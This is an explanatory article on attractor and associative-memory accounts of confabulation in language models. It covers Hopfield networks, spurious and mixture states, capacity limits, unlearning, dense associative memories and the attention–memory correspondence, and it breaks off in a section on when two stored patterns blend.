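# Attractor and associative-memory explanations of confabulation in language models

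## What is confabulation in a language model, and what is an attractor?

A language model is a program that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. Some of what it writes is false, and these errors, which researchers call hallucinations or confabulations, often read just like true statements. One family of explanations borrows from the theory of memory networks, which are artificial neural networks that recall a stored item by settling into a stable state, called an attractor. A memory network can also have attractors that don't correspond to any stored item.

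In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, continue a prompt about a fictitious treaty, "The Treaty of Borgovia, signed in", 20 times. A word-matching test classified all 20 continuations as hallucinations. For the equally fictitious "Edict of Valstrom, proclaimed in 1534", the model invented contents in 19 of 20 continuations. These are trick prompts, but *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, found that models respond to such concepts much as they do to real but rare ones.

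Such answers tend to include specific details. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that knows two countries held trade talks but has no information on the outcome. Its hallucinated answer includes "a comprehensive trade agreement reducing tariffs by 15%". *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on requests for code that cannot work or that depends on things that do not exist, and classed 66% of the resulting hallucinations as confident fabrications. The answers included version numbers, quotations from vendor manuals and troubleshooting tables.

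The answer is fluent, specific, confident and false. Fluency is expected because models are trained to continue text smoothly, and some false answers are expected because no model holds every fact. The combination needs explaining because nothing in the answer reveals the gap in the model's knowledge. A person who had never heard of Borgovia would usually say so, or at least give a vague answer.

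### Hallucination or confabulation

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* uses the word "hallucination" because it is established in machine learning, but acknowledges that it has a different meaning in medicine, where it refers to perceiving something that is not present. A psychologist's essay, *confabulating instead of hallucinating in chatgpt and generative ai errors* (2023), objects that a model's false statements do not come from misperceiving the user's prompt. They look more like ill-grounded memories, which psychologists call confabulations. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, prefers "confabulation" for the same reason, and describes it as a model reconstructing something from patterns without recognising that the result is wrong.

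Some authors use "confabulation" more narrowly. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, reserve it for made-up facts about entities unknown to the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist through any change in how the model is run, such as a different prompt wording or random seed, and calls an error a "semantic illusion" when the model does hold the right information. Both definitions include a cause or a symptom of one. The broad sense, a confident false statement presented as fact, leaves the cause open, which is an advantage when the cause is in dispute.

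In neural-network research, "confabulation" also has an older technical sense: a stable pattern of activity that matches nothing the network has learned. Memory-network theory calls this a spurious state. The shared word makes the attractor account of language models sound better supported than it is. Researchers can check a memory network's stable state directly against the patterns it stored. But when a language model writes a false sentence about a treaty, the text alone doesn't show that a spurious state produced it, so researchers have to establish that separately.

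### The clinical distinction, and an attempt to measure it

*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines confabulations in patients as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with their history, background and situation. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry has been married for 30 years, but when asked how long, he says four months. When asked how he then has four children, he says he adopted them, although they are his biological children.

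Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. This part of the comparison fits language models poorly, since it is far from clear that they believe anything. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) therefore claims only a structural similarity, in that the model produces plausible explanations without access to the causes they describe.

Clinicians have long suspected that there is more than one kind of confabulation. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer in 1901 separated dream-like confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory. The distinction used today is Kopelman's, from 1987, between provoked confabulations, which are replies to direct questions, and spontaneous ones, which occur without any outside stimulus. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in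 temporal consciousness* says this distinction separates phenomena that may have different mechanisms, but notes that some confabulations fit neither type. The most obvious explanation, that people are filling gaps in memory, seems to apply to only some confabulations. According to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gap-filling accounts for some of the momentary confabulations provoked by questions, but studies found no link between it and spontaneous ones.

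The treaty prompt looks like a provocation in Kopelman's sense, because it asserts that the treaty exists and leaves the model to supply the details. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) draws the same parallel for prompts that refer the model to a section that does not exist.

In 2026 *The Character of Confabulation* tried to measure the distinction in a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kopelman's three behavioural features became three numbers:

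- the entropy of the model's token choices (how spread out its probabilities are), standing in for confident delivery
- an elaboration ratio, standing in for the amount of story around the answer
- the gap between self-reported and actual confidence, standing in for failed self-monitoring

The data were 200 outputs from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and its accuracy was 3%. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, its accuracy rose to 17%, and it confabulated on 66% (29% in the spontaneous style and 37% in the provoked style). The automatic labels agreed with 50 hand-labelled examples at κ = 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

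The clinical labels fit loosely here. Every TriviaQA item is a direct question, so all of these errors count as provoked under the clinical definition, and the numbers separate only an elaborate style from a terse one. The jump from refusing to confabulating is more informative. The model had the same weights, and therefore the same stored facts, in both conditions, so missing knowledge alone can't determine whether it invents an answer or says "I don't know".

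### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, the model Kazei examined most closely, has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

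Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the text by calculating a weight for each token up to the current one and taking a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the hidden state, so the vector changes incrementally as it passes through the layers. A model's parametric memory consists of the facts stored in its weights during training, as opposed to facts in the prompt.

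After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, write this step as P = softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are numbers set during training and softmax converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

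A single random draw during sampling can determine whether a language model's answer is true. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". Three correctly named Naypyidaw, and 17 were counted as false. In a typical false continuation, the model named Yangon and went on to describe it.

Output entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the vocabulary, measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. H is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. Low entropy means a confident output, but confidence in this sense is different from an assertive tone. A model could spread its probability over fifty possible years for a treaty and still state whichever one was sampled as fact.

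Low entropy is also a poor guide to truth. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, the model confidently named an actor other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. The average probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The five most confident confabulations reached about 0.95.

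### States, fixed points and basins

Attractors occur in systems that change step by step. The state x is a full description of the system at one moment, and the update rule f turns each state into the next. A fixed point is a state that the rule does not change, so f(x) = x.

A simple example is a system whose state is a single number and whose update rule is f(x) = tanh(2x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.20, then 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, approaching a fixed point near 0.96. Every positive start leads to that point, and every negative start leads to one near −0.96. These two points are attractors because the system returns to them from nearby states. The starting values that lead to an attractor are its basin of attraction, so the positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers form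 the other. Zero, the border between the basins, is also a fixed point, but it is not an attractor because even the slightest change sends the system away from it.

The slope of the rule at a fixed point determines whether the point attracts. Near 0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth of its size. At zero the slope is 2, so each step doubles the displacement. When the state is a vector, a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian replaces the single slope, and the fixed point attracts if all the matrix's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

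People usually picture these dynamics as a ball rolling through a hilly landscape. The ball's position represents the state, and its downhill motion represents the update rule. The valley bottoms are attractors, and the bottom of an unintended valley is a spurious state. The land that drains into a valley is its basin, and a ball on a ridge between two basins can roll into either one.

The valley picture starts to mislead in thousands of dimensions. A good part of a valley on a map lies near its lowest point, but in 2,048 dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is near its edge. Shrinking the radius of a ball-shaped region by 1% leaves only about a billionth of its volume. Real basins also need not be ball-shaped. *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026) mapped the basins of a recurrent network, one that feeds its own state back into itself,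 with six stored memories. Roughly a sixth of 1,200 random starting states led to each memory. The basins looked like octopuses. Each had a small head, where a slight push changed nothing, and long tentacles finely interwoven with those of other basins, where a slight push could lead to a different memory. Most of the volume seemed to be in the tentacles, so a state can be in the right basin and still be very easy to push out of it.

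The picture of a ball rolling into a valley does not fit every system. A high-dimensional system can contract in some directions while it drifts in others, so that it settles onto a surface and then wanders along it. Cherukuri and Varshney call this a manifold attractor. Many update rules also have no quantity that steadily falls the way the ball's height does, and some of them loop forever.

Researchers have to choose what counts as a step in a language model. Cherukuri and Varshney follow the hidden state from layer to layer, while Akarlar treats each newly generated token as a step. Whether either process has attractors in the strict sense is a separate question.

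### Four claims

Attractor explanations of confabulation tend to run together four claims:

- Blend: a false answer mixes parts of several stored facts.
- Missing memory: a false answer appears where the model has no stored fact to recall.
- Default state: during a false answer, the hidden state collapses to a standing internal state that carries little about the question.
- Commitment: once a false answer has begun, the model cannot leave its path.

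Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. No model has a stored fact about the terms of the Treaty of Borgovia, but its answer might or might not borrow clauses from real treaties. The model can produce the correct capital of Myanmar, so missing memory is a poor explanation for why it answers Yangon, but commitment could still explain why the text continues about Yangon after naming it. A model with no attractors could still blend its facts.

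## How can a memory network settle on something it never stored?

The best-known memory network is the Hopfield network. The physicist John Hopfield explained its purpose in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), using a journal reference as an example. If a memory holds the entry "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)", the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to recall all of it, and an ideal memory would cope even with the misspelling "Vannier". Ordinary computer memory finds an item by its address, but a Hopfield network finds it by completing part of its content. The network will complete any fragment, including one that fits no stored item.

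### How the network stores and recalls

The network has N neurons, each with a value S of +1 or −1. (Hopfield's original neurons took the values 1 and 0, but the plus-or-minus version is easier to analyse.) A stored pattern ξ is a list of N such values. Every pair of neurons i and j has a connection with a weight, and storing P patterns means setting all the weights with one formula:

W_ij = (1/N) × the sum of ξ_i ξ_j over all P patterns, with W_ii = 0

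The weight between two neurons is positive if they have the same value in most patterns and negative if they usually differ. This is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose idea is often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". The condition W_ii = 0 means no neuron connects to itself.

Recall starts with the neurons set to the cue. The network then picks a neuron at random and adds up its input from all the others, h_i = Σ_j W_ij S_j, which physicists call the field on that neuron. The neuron becomes +1 if the field is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays as it is if the field is zero. The network repeats this until no neuron changes.

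Hopfield showed that this process has to stop, using an energy function:

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j W_ij S_i S_j

When neuron k flips, only the energy terms containing S_k change. Because the weights are symmetric (W_kj = W_jk), those terms add up to −S_k h_k. The neuron flips only when its sign is opposite to that of its field, so this sum goes from +|h_k| to −|h_k|, and the energy falls by 2|h_k|. Every flip lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left. It has only 2^N possible states, so it must eventually reach one where no neuron flips. Nothing in this argument requires that state to be a stored pattern.

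The argument holds only if the weights are symmetric and the neurons update one at a time. *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026), a teaching paper for physics students, points out that if all the neurons update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever. Hopfield tried random asymmetric weights in a network of 30 neurons. Most runs still ended in a stable state, but a few cycled between two states or wandered around a small region.

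Hopfield then stored five random patterns in 30 neurons and started the network from random states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its exact reverse, and another 5% ended very near one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". When the starting state differed from a stored pattern in at most 5 neurons, the network reached the nearest pattern over 90% of the time, but with 12 neurons wrong it did so only about 20% of the time.

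### A false memory in twelve neurons

A network of 12 neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Divide the neurons into four blocks of three, and let each block stand for a yes-or-no attribute of a scientist, with + for yes. The network stores three imaginary scientists, A, B and C:

| | Block 1: chemist | Block 2: won a prize | Block 3: emigrated | Block 4: wrote a memoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
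| A | + | + | + | − |
| B | + | + | − | + |
| C | + | − | + | + |
| Majority vote | + | + | + | + |

The last row contains the more common value from each column. It describes a prize-winning chemist who emigrated and wrote a memoir, but no such person is in the network's memory.

The storage formula gives the weights. Two neurons in the same block agree in all three patterns, so their weight is 3/12 = 0.25. A neuron in block 1 and a neuron in any other block agree in two patterns and differ in one, so their weight is 1/12. Two neurons in different blocks among 2, 3 and 4 agree in one pattern and differ in two, so their weight is −1/12.

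If all 12 neurons are set to +1, a neuron in block 1 receives 2 × 0.25 from the rest of its block and 9 × 1/12 from the other blocks, so its field is 1.25. A neuron in block 2 receives 2 × 0.25 from the rest of its block, 3 × 1/12 from block 1 and 6 × (−1/12) from blocks 3 and 4, so its field is 0.25. Neurons in blocks 3 and 4 have the same field as those in block 2. Every field is positive and every neuron is already +1, so no neuron changes and the false memory is stable.

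The overlap, m = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i S_i, measures how closely the network's state resembles a stored pattern. An overlap of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation and −1 means an exact reversal. The false memory matches each of the three stored scientists on 9 neurons and differs on 3, so its overlap with each is (9 − 3)/12 = ½.

The energy is −½ times the sum over all neurons of value times field. For the false memory this is −½ × (3 × 1.25 + 9 × 0.25) = −3. In a stored pattern, every neuron has a field of size 0.75 with the same sign as its value, so the energy is −½ × 12 × 0.75 = −4.5. The false memory is still an energy valley, but a shallower one than the stored patterns.

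The false memory is stable because the weights record only pairs of attributes. Each pair in it is true of at least one stored scientist: A won a prize and emigrated, B won a prize and wrote a memoir, and C emigrated and wrote a memoir. No weight records whether any one scientist did all three.

The false memory is also as definite as a real one. Hopfield contrasted the network with earlier linear memories, which respond to a mixed cue with a mixed output, such as 60% of one item and 40% of another. In a Hopfield network each neuron must end up at +1 or −1, so a blend of three patterns has no intermediate values to distinguish it from a stored pattern.

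With only 12 neurons, a single error can destroy the false memory, while a stored pattern always recovers from one. If one neuron in block 2 flips, its own field would restore it, but the fields on the other two neurons in the block turn negative. The false memory recovers if the flipped neuron updates before the other two, which has a one-in-three chance. Otherwise the whole block flips and the network ends in C. This fragility comes mostly from the network's small size. With 1,200 neurons in the same four blocks, the weakest field in the false memory is about 0.5, and one flipped neuron shifts any field by at most 0.005, so the false memory recovers from any 99 errors.

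*'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) gives a similar example, in which a 16-neuron network stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", and "Walter, grey" appears as a spurious memory. White and black are opposite patterns, so they cancel and leave grey to determine the colour, while the two Walters outweigh the one Harold. Hopfield and colleagues call such associations "illogical" but perhaps plausible, since they come from correlations among the memories. According to the blend claim, language models make this kind of error.

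### Crosstalk and the capacity limit

The three scientists have zero overlap with one another, so they don't interfere. Random patterns usually overlap a little by chance, and these overlaps disturb recall. If the network is in one stored pattern, the field on neuron i is approximately

h_i ≈ ξ_i + crosstalk

where the crosstalk adds up the value of every other pattern at neuron i, multiplied by that pattern's overlap with the one being recalled. The neuron flips to the wrong value if the crosstalk opposes ξ_i and is larger than 1.

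In a network of N neurons, two random patterns typically overlap by about 1/√N, so the crosstalk from P patterns has a typical size of √(P/N). With 1,000 neurons and 50 patterns, this is about 0.22, and only about four neurons in a million flip. With 138 patterns it is 0.37, and between three and four of the 1,000 neurons flip at the first step. Each wrong neuron then disturbs the others further. Caprioti and colleagues describe how, beyond this load, a single flip can set off an avalanche that ruins the recall.

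Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that the limit for very large networks with random patterns is about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Just below this limit, the network recalls each pattern with about 1.5% of neurons wrong, but above it, no proper recall state exists near the pattern. Hopfield had already estimated the limit at about 0.15 from simulations. Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, refined the calculation and found only a slight increase, and could not confirm an earlier estimate of 0.144. Recall without any errors has a stricter limit of N/(2 ln N) patterns for N neurons, or about 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons.

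The 12-neuron network has a load of 0.25, well over 0.138, but all three of its patterns are stable because they have no crosstalk. Crosstalk therefore can't have produced the false memory. A memory network can perfectly recall everything it stored and still have stable states that it never stored.

Similar patterns interfere with each other more than random ones. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 neurons, seven of them random and the eighth a near-copy of one of the others. Two random patterns differ in about 50 places. When the near-copy differed from its original in 30 places, both patterns were usually stable. At 20 places, they had shifted but were usually still distinct, and at 10 they had often merged into one. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, explain that a state close to one of two similar patterns is also close to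 the other, so the update rule pulls it toward both. The projection rule, a different formula for the weights, corrects for correlations between patterns, and dense associative memories raise the capacity by using a steeper energy function.

### Kinds of spurious state

The simplest spurious states are reversed patterns, in which every neuron has the opposite of its stored value. The energy contains only products of two neurons' values, so flipping all the signs leaves it unchanged, and the reverse of a stable pattern is also stable. The reverse of scientist A is someone who is not a chemist, won no prize, did not emigrate and wrote a memoir.

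Mixture states combine several patterns by majority vote, as in the 12-neuron example. According to Yampolskaya and Mehta, the most common spurious attractors mix an odd number of patterns. An even number produces ties. Two unrelated patterns, for instance, disagree on half of the neurons, and the vote leaves the values of those neurons undetermined. A mixture can also include reversed patterns, so each set of three patterns has eight possible mixtures.

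The 12-neuron network has 14 stable states. In any stable state, all the neurons in a block have the same value, because they pull each other toward it. That leaves 16 candidates, and checking the fields rules out (−,+,+,+) and its reverse. The remaining 14 are the three stored patterns, their three reverses and eight mixtures, so 11 are spurious.

The total number of mixtures grows at least exponentially with the number of stored patterns, P. For large P, Amit and colleagues put the number of three-pattern mixtures at about (2P)³/3!. For 20 patterns, the exact number of these three-pattern combinations is 9,120.

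Spin-glass states, the last kind, have only chance-level overlap with every stored pattern. They are named after magnetic materials whose atoms freeze in a disordered arrangement. Amit and colleagues link them to mixtures. In a large network with few patterns, the energy per neuron is −0.5 for a stored pattern and −0.375 for a mixture of three. As a mixture includes more patterns, its energy approaches −1/π (about −0.318), which is also the energy of spin-glass states at very low load. A spin-glass state is roughly a mixture of so many patterns that none is recognisable.

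Mixtures do not simply become more common as the load rises. Crosstalk roughens the energy landscape and wipes out their shallow valleys long before it destroys the stored patterns. For large networks with random patterns and no noise, Amit and colleagues found these ranges:

| Patterns per neuron | Stored patterns | Three-pattern mixtures | Spin-glass states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Stable, lowest energy | Stable | Stable |
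| 0.03 to 0.051 | Stable, lowest energy | Absent | Stable |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | Stable | Absent | Stable, lower energy than stored patterns |
| Above 0.138 | Absent | Absent | Stable |

A false memory in a lightly loaded Hopfield network may be a readable combination of a few stored items, but in an overloaded network it tends to resemble nothing in particular. An attractor account that explains false answers as blends therefore needs something like the lightly loaded case, since overloading would point towards spin-glass states instead.

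Noise also removes mixtures before it removes stored patterns. In a noisy version of the network, neurons sometimes take the value opposite to their field, and a temperature setting T determines how often. With few patterns, the stored ones remain stable up to T = 1, but the mixtures are stable only below about 0.46. Between those temperatures, the network can recall its patterns and their reverses but can't settle into a mixture.

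### Recognising a false state

The false memory in the 12-neuron network has a higher energy than the stored patterns, but energy alone can't always identify what a network has recalled. In an exercise by Caprioti and colleagues, a network of 100 neurons, arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, stores a pattern of vertical stripes and a pattern of horizontal stripes. The two patterns have zero overlap but the same energy, so a plot of the energy can't show which one the network has recalled.

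Both of those patterns were stored, so the exercise does not involve a false memory, but the same reasoning applies to some false memories. Apart from a constant, the energy is −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps, so it depends on how strongly a state matches the stored patterns, not on which patterns it matches or whether the match is reversed. A reversed pattern is therefore a false memory with the same energy as the original. At loads between 0.051 and 0.138, spin-glass states have lower energy than the stored patterns, so choosing the lowest-energy state would pick a false memory.

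Caprioti and colleagues have students plot the overlap between the network's state and each stored pattern. An overlap of +1 with one pattern means correct recall, −1 means a reversed pattern, and intermediate values for all the patterns mean a spurious state, which the paper's figures label a "hallucination". This works because the students have the list of stored patterns, which nobody has for a language model.

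Hopfield found two ways for a network to register that a cue is unfamiliar. One uses neurons that are either on (1) or off (0). The state in which all of them are off is always stable, but the network rarely ends there. Raising the threshold that every neuron's input must exceed makes this state a likely endpoint for any cue that does not resemble a stored pattern closely enough, so ending there indicates that the cue is unfamiliar. Without the raised threshold, the network is what Hopfield called a "forced categorizer", which has to assign every cue to something.

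The other signal appeared in an overloaded network, with 500 patterns in 100 neurons. None of the stored patterns was stable, so recall was impossible. But neurons changed faster at the start when the cue was unfamiliar, and this difference was enough to tell familiar and unfamiliar cues apart most of the time. A network can therefore hold information about whether an item is familiar even when it can't reproduce the item.

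### Unlearning

Hopfield and colleagues tried to remove spurious states by running the storage rule backwards. They started the network from a random state, let it settle, and then slightly weakened the state it reached by subtracting a small multiple ε of S_i S_j from each connection weight. They did this whether the final state was a stored memory or a spurious one.

They tested this on 32 neurons storing five patterns, with ε = 0.01 (in their version the weights are not divided by N). Before unlearning, the easiest pattern to reach attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced this ratio to about 1.4 and cut the share of starts that ended in spurious states. Two simpler changes, limiting the size of the weights and adding a threshold effect, did not match this improvement.

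Unlearning makes access more even because deep valleys also tend to be wide, so random starts reach them more often and unlearning raises them more. Hopfield and colleagues say that only a detailed analysis shows why spurious states are so sensitive to the procedure, but the 12-neuron network gives some idea. Its false memory depends on fields of only 0.25, and each unlearning step applied to it lowers those fields by about 0.009, so it becomes unstable at the 28th step. By then the weakest fields in the three stored patterns have fallen only from 0.75 to about 0.63. Destroying a stored pattern by unlearning it directly would take 82 steps.

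The difference between 28 and 82 steps is a limited margin of safety, since Hopfield and colleagues found that too much unlearning eventually destroys the stored memories as well. They noted a parallel with Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison's hypothesis that dreaming sleep serves to weaken unwanted associations. The simulations show that such a mechanism could work mathematically, but they are not evidence that brains use it.

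### Overloaded networks as a model of psychosis

The psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman used spurious states to model mental illness in *Computer simulations of neural information processing and the schizophrenia-mania dichotomy* (1987). Hoffman stored more and more patterns in a Hopfield network until it began to settle into "parasitic" states that matched none of them. These states could also divert the network even when it finally settled elsewhere. Hoffman compared the parasitic states to hallucinations and delusions, and the diversions to a patient's sense that an outside force controls their mind. Making the network more random produced a different disturbance, which Hoffman likened to mania.

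According to *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues, 2019), Hoffman offered no biological evidence that schizophrenia involves memory overload and relied on a resemblance between the network's behaviour and patients' symptoms. A later model, from 1989, had more biological motivation because it replaced overload with excessive pruning of connections. Pruning is a normal part of adolescent brain development, and some researchers suspected that it goes too far in schizophrenia. When the model lost 80% of its connections, its recall became fragmented, and parts of the network sometimes settled into patterns that belonged to no stored memory.

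The pruning model predicts that hallucinations always come with memory problems, but some patients who hallucinate have intact memory. In 1995 David Horn and Eytan Ruppin therefore proposed a network with weaker outside input, stronger internal connections and more noise. It could still recall its stored patterns when cued, but it also began to recall them without a cue, producing genuine memories at the wrong time. Hallucinations thus have at least two explanations in memory networks, and only one involves spurious states.

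### Prototype states

A network can settle on a state it never stored without making a mistake. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) studied networks that store many similar examples. The individual examples may stop being stable, while a typical member of the group, which the network never stored, becomes a strong attractor. They call this attractor a prototype state.

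For example, suppose a large network stores 20 noisy copies of one template, each with a random 10% of its neurons flipped. Each copy has an overlap of 0.8 with the template and about 0.64 with every other copy. At a neuron where one copy differs from the template, that copy's own contribution to the field is 1. The other 19 copies together contribute about 19 × 0.64 × 0.8 = 9.7 in the opposite direction, so the neuron flips to the template's value, as do the other neurons where the copy differs from the template. The network can't recall any of the 20 copies and recalls the template instead.

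The crosstalk that spoils the recall of unrelated patterns is useful here because it averages out the noise. McAlister and colleagues found that a prototype attracts more strongly when there are more examples and when the examples are more similar. A network could hold several prototypes at once, and they could form even when the number of stored examples was well above the usual capacity.

McAlister and colleagues report, citing a 2017 study by Gorman and others, that prototype states can be told apart from spurious ones by how the network stores them. They compare energy profiles, which show how much each neuron contributes to the total energy. In the 12-neuron network, for example, every neuron in a stored pattern has a field of size 0.75, so all of them contribute equally. In the false memory, the three neurons in block 1 have fields of size 1.25 and the other nine have fields of size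 0.25. A profile can reveal this unevenness without a list of the stored patterns, but it can't distinguish a reversed pattern from the original, because their profiles are identical.

Prototypes and mixtures both arise by something close to a majority vote, but they differ in what the network combines. Taking the typical value across 20 views of one face gives a good guess at the face, but doing the same across three scientists produces a fourth who doesn't exist. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) goes further, treating the appearance of spurious states in generative models as the onset of generalisation.

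## Do newer memory networks still form false memories?

Newer memory networks still form false memories, though the conditions depend on the design. The older Hopfield network that stored three scientists could recall all of them, but it also had a stable state for a fourth scientist who didn't exist. In the best-known modern network, a blend of two patterns is stable only when the network can no longer separate the two. A 2025 variant again allows perfect recall and stable blends in the same network. Some researchers who study image generators now see spurious states as a good sign.

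### A steeper energy function

Apart from constants, the energy of a Hopfield network is minus the sum of (ξ·S)² over the stored patterns. The dot product ξ·S is the number of neurons that agree with the pattern minus the number that differ. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function F:

E = −Σ F(ξ·S), with F(x) = x^n

Setting n = 2 gives the Hopfield network, and a larger n gives a dense associative memory. Each neuron still takes whichever value lowers the energy.

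Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, explain the gain in capacity by comparing a signal with noise. Suppose the network is in one of its P stored patterns. That pattern matches the state on all N neurons, so it holds each neuron in place with a strength of about N^(n−1). The other patterns match only by chance. Together they disturb the neuron with a typical strength of √(k P N^(n−1)), where k is 1 for n = 2, 3 for n = 3 and 15 for n = 4. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

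√(k P / N^(n−1))

For n = 2, this is the crosstalk formula for a Hopfield network, √(P/N), which gives 0.37 for 138 patterns in 1,000 neurons. At the same ratio, a network of that size can store about 46,000 patterns for n = 3 and about 9.2 million for n = 4. Capacity grows because raising a small chance match to a high power makes it negligible next to a perfect match.

Steepness also weakens mixtures, which match several stored patterns moderately instead of matching one perfectly. In a network of 1,200 neurons that stores the three scientists, the false memory has a dot product of 600 with each of them. With n = 2, its energy valley is 75% as deep as that of a stored pattern, since 3 × 600² is three quarters of 1,200². With n = 4, it is only 19% as deep.

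The false memory also becomes easier to disrupt as n increases. With n = 2, it recovers from any 99 errors, but with n = 4, about 35 errors in one block can prevent recovery. A stored pattern becomes more robust, recovering from about 265 errors in one block with n = 4, up from about 200 with n = 2.

The false memory is still stable in a large network, no matter how steep the function is. All three patterns match it equally well, and at least two of them support each of its values, so they outweigh any pattern that opposes that value. Setting n = 4 removes the false memory only in the original 12-neuron network, where flipping a single neuron is a large enough change to lower the energy.

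### From memory networks to attention

In 2017 Mete Demircigil and others replaced the power with an exponential, which raised the capacity further. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, then adapted this exponential version so that the state x could be any list of numbers, not just +1s and −1s. The result is the log-sum-exp energy:

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β ξ·x) + ½ x·x + constant

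The first term falls as the state aligns with a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The sharpness, β, controls how heavily the network weights the best match.

One update has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the state with every stored pattern, and multiply each result by β.
2. Apply softmax to these scores to get a weight for each pattern.
3. Replace the state with the average of the stored patterns, using these weights.

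Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update always brings the energy to a steady value.

Attention in a transformer has the same form. The model multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors of the tokens it can attend to by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by √d, where d is the length of a key, and applies softmax to get the weights for an average of the values. The query corresponds to the state, the keys to the stored patterns and 1/√d to β. The main difference is that attention compares the query with keys but averages values, while the memory network uses the same patterns for both steps. The stored patterns here represent tokens of the current text, not facts stored in the model's weights, and a layer performs the update only once.

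One update is often enough for recall. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that it brings the state very close to the right pattern if that pattern is well separated from the others. The remaining error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. A pattern's separation is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other stored pattern.

They also proved that capacity for random patterns grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in each pattern. At one of their settings, the guarantee covers only seven patterns of 20 dimensions. For patterns of 100 dimensions, the same formula gives more than 40 billion.

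A log-sum-exp memory can settle into three kinds of fixed point:

- a state close to one stored pattern
- an average of a subset of patterns that resemble each other, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state
- an average of all the patterns

Despite its name, a metastable state is an attractor. The network ends there even if it starts from one of the patterns in the average. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly averaged over all the patterns, while those in higher layers averaged over subsets.

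### When two patterns blend

The smallest case that shows when blending happens is a network that stores two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and their dot product is 0. After one update, the state is a weighted average of the two patterns, (a, b), where a is the weight on (1, 0), b is the weight on (0, 1), and a + b = 1.

The next update gives new shares proportional to exp(βa) and exp(βb). If d = a − b is the difference between the shares, the new difference is

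(exp(βa) − exp(βb)) / (exp(βa) + exp(βb)) = tanh(βd/2)

At a fixed point the difference stays the same, so d = tanh(βd/2). The even blend, d = 0, always satisfies this equation. The slope of the rule there is β/2, so the blend attracts while β is below 2 and repels once β is above it. At exactly 2 it is still the only resting point, though the state approaches it very slowly. Above 2, two new resting points appear, one on each side:

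| Sharpness β | Share of the nearer pattern | Share of the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
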